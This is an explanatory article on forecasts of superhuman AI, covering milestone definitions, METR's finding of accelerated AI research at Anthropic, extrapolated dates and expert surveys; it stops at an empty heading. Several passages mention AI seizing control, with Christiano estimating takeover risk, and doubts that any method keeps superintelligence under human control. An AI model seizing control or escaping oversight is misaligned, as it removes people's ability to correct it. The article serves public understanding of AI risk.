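# Timelines to superhuman AI and the argument for using early public alarm to prepare safeguards

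## What is being forecast, and how the argument from early alarm runs

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability or effect on the world. Current forecasts for AI that surpasses human experts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some researchers and campaigners hold that public alarm is useful if it comes before the technology does, because people would then start work on safeguards sooner, or would slow the technology until the safeguards were ready. Others expect early alarm to achieve nothing or do harm. The value of a warning depends on how long people have to act on it, so this disagreement is hard to resolve without considering timelines.

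### The milestones

Forecasters who give different dates are often forecasting different events. The broadest event is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that later modellers often turned this definition into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The definition depends on a system's effect on society, not its capability, so a fairly unsophisticated system could qualify if every firm adopted it.

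AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the group's largest survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents had to consider whether machines could do the tasks, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. They also had to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. A machine that could draft a contract but not wire a house would not meet this standard. Other writers use the term for easier standards. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an annual questionnaire from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, HLMI covers only cognitive tasks.

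Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term and the least settled. Loosely, it means AI that matches capable humans across most mental work. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level or above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments for predicting world events), sets a higher bar. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The definition used by Metaculus, a public forecasting website, includes robotic ability but not long projects. *Shrinking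 AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a model could therefore meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this more precisely using "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. An SAR must have as much research taste as a human research staff would have if every member were as good as the best one, and it must also be able to do all the company's coding.

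Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same group's test for it is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not fill all of them at once.

An SAR might be bad at other jobs, such as tax law, but forecasters care about it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. A company with an SAR could use it to develop its successors, and in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects a TED-AI to follow quickly. Forecasters disagree about how quickly, so even the same people give the two milestones different odds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues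 (2026) all judged that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A journalist who took the lower figure could accurately report that the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI in 2027, or that it expects superhuman AI later, depending on which milestone the journalist meant.

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the gap between three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside one company, then enters widely used products, and then measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within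 two months. For safeguards, the earliest stage matters most, because a dangerous capability can do damage before it is on general sale. Some dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, may also arrive before AGI by any definition.

Definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also describe people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, who reach very different conclusions. And dates can diverge when the milestones barely differ. Grace and colleagues asked separately about HLMI and "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, but suggest that the framing of the questions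 may be responsible.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast date such as 2047 summarises a probability distribution. It is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A planner who aims to be ready by that year therefore has a 50% chance of being late, even if the forecast is sound. Quartiles show the spread, with a 25% chance that the event comes before the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it comes after the upper one. Timelines tend to stretch further after the median than before it, because an event that has not happened yet cannot come earlier than today but could take centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

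A group's median can be calculated in more than one way, and different methods can yield different years from the same answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle expert's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The results also depend on how the question is asked. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they gave years and asked for probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, concludes that the evidence is too limited for anyone to be sure of a date, and that people should plan for that uncertainty.

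Many forecasts also carry a condition that people tend to leave out when repeating them. The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, though this is rough because group medians do not multiply exactly. By the same calculation, the chance reaches 50% only after 2050.

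Another condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development, matters more for the argument about alarm. Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Mowshowitz notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments do limit the pace. So a person can believe a forecast of 2027 and, without contradiction, work to delay that date. If a slowdown came first, a missed date would not by itself show that the forecaster was wrong.

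### The argument in four premises

Public alarm means widespread and visible worry about AI risk, whatever caused it. The case for raising it early rests on four premises:

1. Superhuman AI may come soon enough to matter, but it has not come yet.
2. People can raise the alarm before it arrives.
3. Alarm moves governments, companies and researchers to act.
4. The time or effort gained yields safeguards that work.

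The conclusion needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at 24%. They are not really independent, though. An early date for superhuman AI makes the matter more pressing, but it also leaves less time for alarm to spread, for legislatures to respond and for researchers to find anything that works. Even a one-in-four chance of reducing a harm as grave as human extinction may be worth considerable effort, provided that the alarm does not make things worse if any premise is false.

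The time in the last premise can come from a head start, where work on safeguards begins earlier, or from a delay, where dangerous AI arrives later. Suppose that serious work would otherwise begin in 2028 and dangerous AI would arrive in 2035, which leaves seven years. Starting work in 2026 would leave nine years, as would holding the technology back until 2037. A head start requires only that some people begin early, while a delay requires restraint from everyone near the frontier, including those who were never alarmed.

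A head start and a delay also allow different kinds of work. Ord, in an earlier analysis of the timing of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), found that setting a direction and building up a field are worth more when done early, while other labour is worth more later. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, in a 2022 essay on "buying time", especially value what they call end time, the period just before powerful AI arrives, when researchers are most numerous and can study something close to the real system. Only a delay can add end time. Alarm might produce both a head start and a delay. On Larsen and colleagues' account, companies that come to fear the risk would do less research on making AI more capable and publish less of it, which would cause delay. They might also move staff to safety research, which would add effort without changing when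 powerful AI arrives. If an SAR is a year away, there is little time for a head start. Lifland and colleagues accordingly want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Awareness, concern and salience

Whether public alarm has risen depends on how it is measured. One measure is awareness, the share of people who name AI as a danger without being prompted. For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counted anyone who wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware, but did not count "technology", which it considered too vague. The author calls the method rough, and some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously.

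Concern is what people express when a pollster brings the subject up. A respondent can easily say they are very concerned about a dozen things in one questionnaire. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Good Authority, a political science site, stresses that people have to make this comparison because their time and attention are limited. Of awareness, concern and salience, salience is the hardest to define, and Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory in the research literature. A voter may list AI as an extinction risk, tell a pollster that it is very worrying, and then choose a candidate based on the price of food. This voter is aware of the risk and concerned about it, but AI has little salience for them, so a politician who wants their vote has little reason to act on it.

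Who is alarmed also matters. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, an essay on sudden rises in concern, distinguishes alarm among the general public from alarm among a small group of decision-makers. A safety agreement between AI companies might need only the companies' leaders to be worried, while national regulation might need concern within government.

### What counts as a safeguard

Safeguards include several kinds of work. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, ideally before release, so that a bad result gives the company a reason to hold it back. Security staff protect the trained model and the method of training it from theft, which Lifland and colleagues consider a current threat from China. Laws can require companies to do any of this work. An international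 agreement would extend the requirement to companies in other countries, which might otherwise continue without these safeguards.

In this argument, laws and agreements serve as safeguards and also give other safeguards time to mature. A treaty that halts the largest training projects would do both. Alignment research does not provide extra time, and the added years help with alignment only if the research produces a method that works on superhuman systems.

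### Which premise each camp disputes

Some people accept every step of the argument. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, blames low public awareness for the failure of bills such as SB-1047, a Californian AI safety measure, arguing that people have no reason to solve a problem they do not see.

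Sceptics about the technology reject the claim that superhuman AI may come soon. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats the inevitability of superhuman AI as a story told by technology "prophets" who cast themselves as humanity's only protectors. Forecasters with later dates make the milder objection that a median forecast of 2050 weakens the case for haste, though it also leaves more years in which an early start could help.

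Others doubt that the public can be alarmed in advance, at least by talk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that such talk fails to move people because they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. A related view is that only a warning shot, a harmful or frightening incident short of catastrophe, will alarm the public. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

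Others accept that people may become alarmed but doubt that much will follow. Companies that believe they are in a race may not slow down, however worried their leaders are. Critics who see concern about extinction as a distraction from present harms expect some response, but think it will address the wrong problem.

Even some people who fear AI dispute the last premise, that the time gained yields working safeguards. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the view that safety work is best done just before the dangerous system exists, or is nearly useless ahead of time. If either is true, a head start is worth little. Critics of delay also warn that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one build AGI first. Larsen and colleagues still advocate buying time, but Larsen considers this risk the strongest argument against it.

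## The case that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years

People who expect superhuman AI soon mainly point to signs that recursive self-improvement has begun inside AI companies. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published evidence that it was already having a large effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Within days, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

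### What METR found at Anthropic

The evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used to train models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

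METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most jobs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it may not apply to more complex work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's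 earlier scores may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

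METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration as of autumn 2026, "perhaps" 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first picked up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's current share below 50% after allowing for growth in the computing power available for experiments.

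Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR published only the conclusion of that analysis, which was that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

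Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR cautioned that much of the nonpublic evidence could be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public data suggest that Anthropic's pace has increased, though by an uncertain amount. Readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept that AI is the main cause of the increase.

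The finding also has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take extra precautions. One of the policy's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted material, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they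 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase (0.72) to the original 1 gives about 1.7. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 and treating the speed-up as multiplicative gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.

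The figure surprised the forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of any of them, yet less than three months earlier his model had put the chance of reaching it by November 2026 below 4%. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

Lifland and colleagues stress that this means much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because employees' work is only one driver of progress. Cotra shows how large the difference could be by asking what it would take for AI to double the overall pace.

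AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find algorithms that use this power more efficiently. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. Suppose each source used to supply half of the progress. To double the total, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

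Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of each:

progress on algorithms ∝ √labour × √computing power for experiments

With computing power for experiments growing no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. The longer a company keeps up the faster pace, the sooner it uses up the easy ideas, so it needs still more labour to avoid slowing down. Cotra ends up with a labour gain of about 10 times. For the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7, with the sources of progress split evenly, the same steps imply that algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes nearly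 six times the labour, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

A tenfold gain in this sense is more than a team of ten could provide, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which fits surprisingly well. But the match is weak support, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, and Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

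### From the speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. Most of them simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
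| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing amount of extra speed that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI that keeps accelerating through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimates | February 2027 (median) |

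The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. They consider it cautious in one respect, because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. The labour and automation-level methods also leave out this acceleration. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour method's date too early.

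The automation-level method uses Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI handles. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the same graph and reached a similar result, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The method based on ECI points gives December if staff accurately reported past speed-ups. It gives July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, because all of the gain must have come within twelve months.

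These methods agree quite closely, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic over much the same period, so if the company's last year was unusual, they would all be wrong in the same direction.

The last method uses the project's full AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI research. Because many of its inputs are uncertain, the forecasters run it many times with different values and look at the spread of results. In November they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by as much as METR's estimates implied. The median date for an SAR in these runs was February 2027. This is sooner than in the research-taste method because the model includes further automation and because AI in these runs usually starts with better research taste. In the median case, its taste is as good as a median human researcher's by September 2026. The date moves later if the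 runs must also match an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than is typical in the other runs.

The problem with filtering this way is that a model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may be wrong, in which case the few runs that match might match for the wrong reasons. The forecasters accept that the model went wrong somewhere. They explored several explanations but could not reach strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn their main findings.

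They said that, without a deliberate slowdown, an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but they did not forecast February themselves. They were less sure that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

METR's evidence supports the SAR forecast better than the TED-AI one because it concerns only AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that it therefore cannot show that a superhuman researcher would soon master everything else. Davidson (2026), whose toy model appears in the table, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, he nevertheless calls it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

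For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort even if computing power stays fixed, and the extra effort must produce better AI. Davidson found the first effect much stronger than expected. The doubled pace is also evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block large gains from the start. A shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks this was always the more plausible objection. He considers runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

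### A worked extrapolation

These methods are easiest to understand through a simpler forecast from three months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is AI good enough at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is an easier milestone than an SAR, which also needs research taste.

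The forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If this quantity doubles at a steady rate, then:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that the part of it above 1 would double every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

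Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the threshold by more than half delays the predicted date by only about four months, because growth is so fast by then. The date depends far more on how much AI helps now, and the evidence on that conflicts. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average multiplier of 4. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

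The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues. If staff always exaggerate by about the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected, since it depends only on growth. But the earlier figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth might come from the change in method.

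### How the team's forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier since April 2025, when it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway self-improvement shifted from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because he still thought it was the most likely single year. Eli Lifland expected a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, in 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028.

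In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's report, eleven months later, was evidence of such an early speed-up.

Forecasts had started to move earlier again before METR reported. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Both forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because of the performance of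 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

By August the team was less happy with this measure, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The team added forecasts based on coding uplift and on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians moved slightly earlier. The team found the agreement somewhat reassuring, but admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs.

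The forecasters also adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead's result from the model was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he thought too confident and cut to 60%. At that point Kokotajlo put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. In November all the forecasters thought 2027 likely.

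The milestone and the conditions behind these dates changed between updates, so the dates do not form a single series. Until August, some authors assumed that nobody would slow AI down, while the project's published notes suggested that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. Even so, the team's views have shifted by years, in both directions, in nineteen months, and the November forecast is likely to change too.

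### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's report covers a single company, but later in November, figures from OpenAI gave some sign of acceleration elsewhere. The figures cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result as loss, which is lower the better the model predicts unseen text.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, cannot explain this acceleration because the measurement excludes it.

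The steep line in the graph may have a less dramatic cause than self-improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. The line bends at about the time of a model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research paying off at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten. gw does not claim to be sure of this, but treats it as the default explanation. The steep line also covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a burst from a lasting trend.

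A fall in loss does not necessarily bring an equal gain in ability either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures, one of them the ECI, show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but it reviewed the note proposing this less thoroughly than its usual research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points to drawbacks in using loss to set limits on AI development.

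### Who else expects it soon

Some people who find the evidence persuasive still forecast later dates than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody slowed development. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects full automation around 2040. But he sees a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

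One of the starkest forecasts comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen on a November podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He thinks AI is less likely to actually seize control, and puts the chance of that happening in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over a longer period, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

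Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still rapidly improving, and the American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under human control. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve, which would leave people very little time to check it.

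## The case for later dates and wider uncertainty

Larger and more varied groups of forecasters mostly give later dates than the AI Futures Project. Few of their members have seen an AI company's internal data or built models of how AI research might speed itself up. That leaves them less informed, but also less likely to share the assumptions of one small circle. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published one of the earlier polls of experts, and several larger ones have followed:

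| Source | Asked | Who answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 experts | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | | Every occupation automatable | 2164 |
| | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
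| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 forecasts | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| | | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

### The LEAP panel

The AGI forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), comes from its eighth survey, or "wave". The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 if it does. Together, these figures imply, very roughly, a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 and three in five by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median of 2047. The standard for AGI is demanding but fixed, because it compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025.

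The panellists expected AI to keep improving. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. But the typical expert expected it to take about twenty years after 2030 for AI to be able to do everyone's desk work. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to make that gap much shorter.

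The institute also asked the experts how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. The top two levels roughly match the definition of transformative AI, so the experts in effect gave it a combined 35% chance by 2040, well above the 20% or so they gave AGI by 2039. These figures need not agree, because one is an average and the other comes from medians, but the 2050 date alone understates how much impact the panel expected from AI by 2040.

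Its members also disagree widely with one another. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology commentator, cited their forecasts from the first wave, in summer 2025, of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put this at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

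### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP's members gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen. Strictly, they were forecasting a vote rather than AGI itself. Nobody can directly measure whether a machine outperforms professionals in every occupation, so a vote gives the institute a way to settle the question and reward people who forecast well.

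A similar question design drew criticism in the first wave. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who felt sure that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance of a majority for it. Someone who saw a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panellist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expected no votes for it, could reasonably give the same answer. In December 2025 the institute reworded the finding to describe the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid", although one of the researchers continued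 to defend the question's design.

The AGI question does not have this flaw, because respondents gave the probability of a definite result, a majority vote. The 80% is therefore the probability that a system exists, that a company sells it and that most of an expert panel agree that it qualifies. A company could have such a system for a year before releasing it, and experts could then argue for years over whether it had met the standard in *every* occupation. Both delays would make the forecast date later than the date of the capability. An over-excited panel could also declare AGI too early, though the strict definition makes this less likely.

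A further complication is that the institute's summary describes AGI in two ways. The main text sets the standard at the level of a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation, while a footnote sets it at "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's standard requires more skill but less breadth. A system that wrote software and legal briefs better than anyone alive but could not manage a school might meet the second standard but not the first.

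### What AI researchers expect

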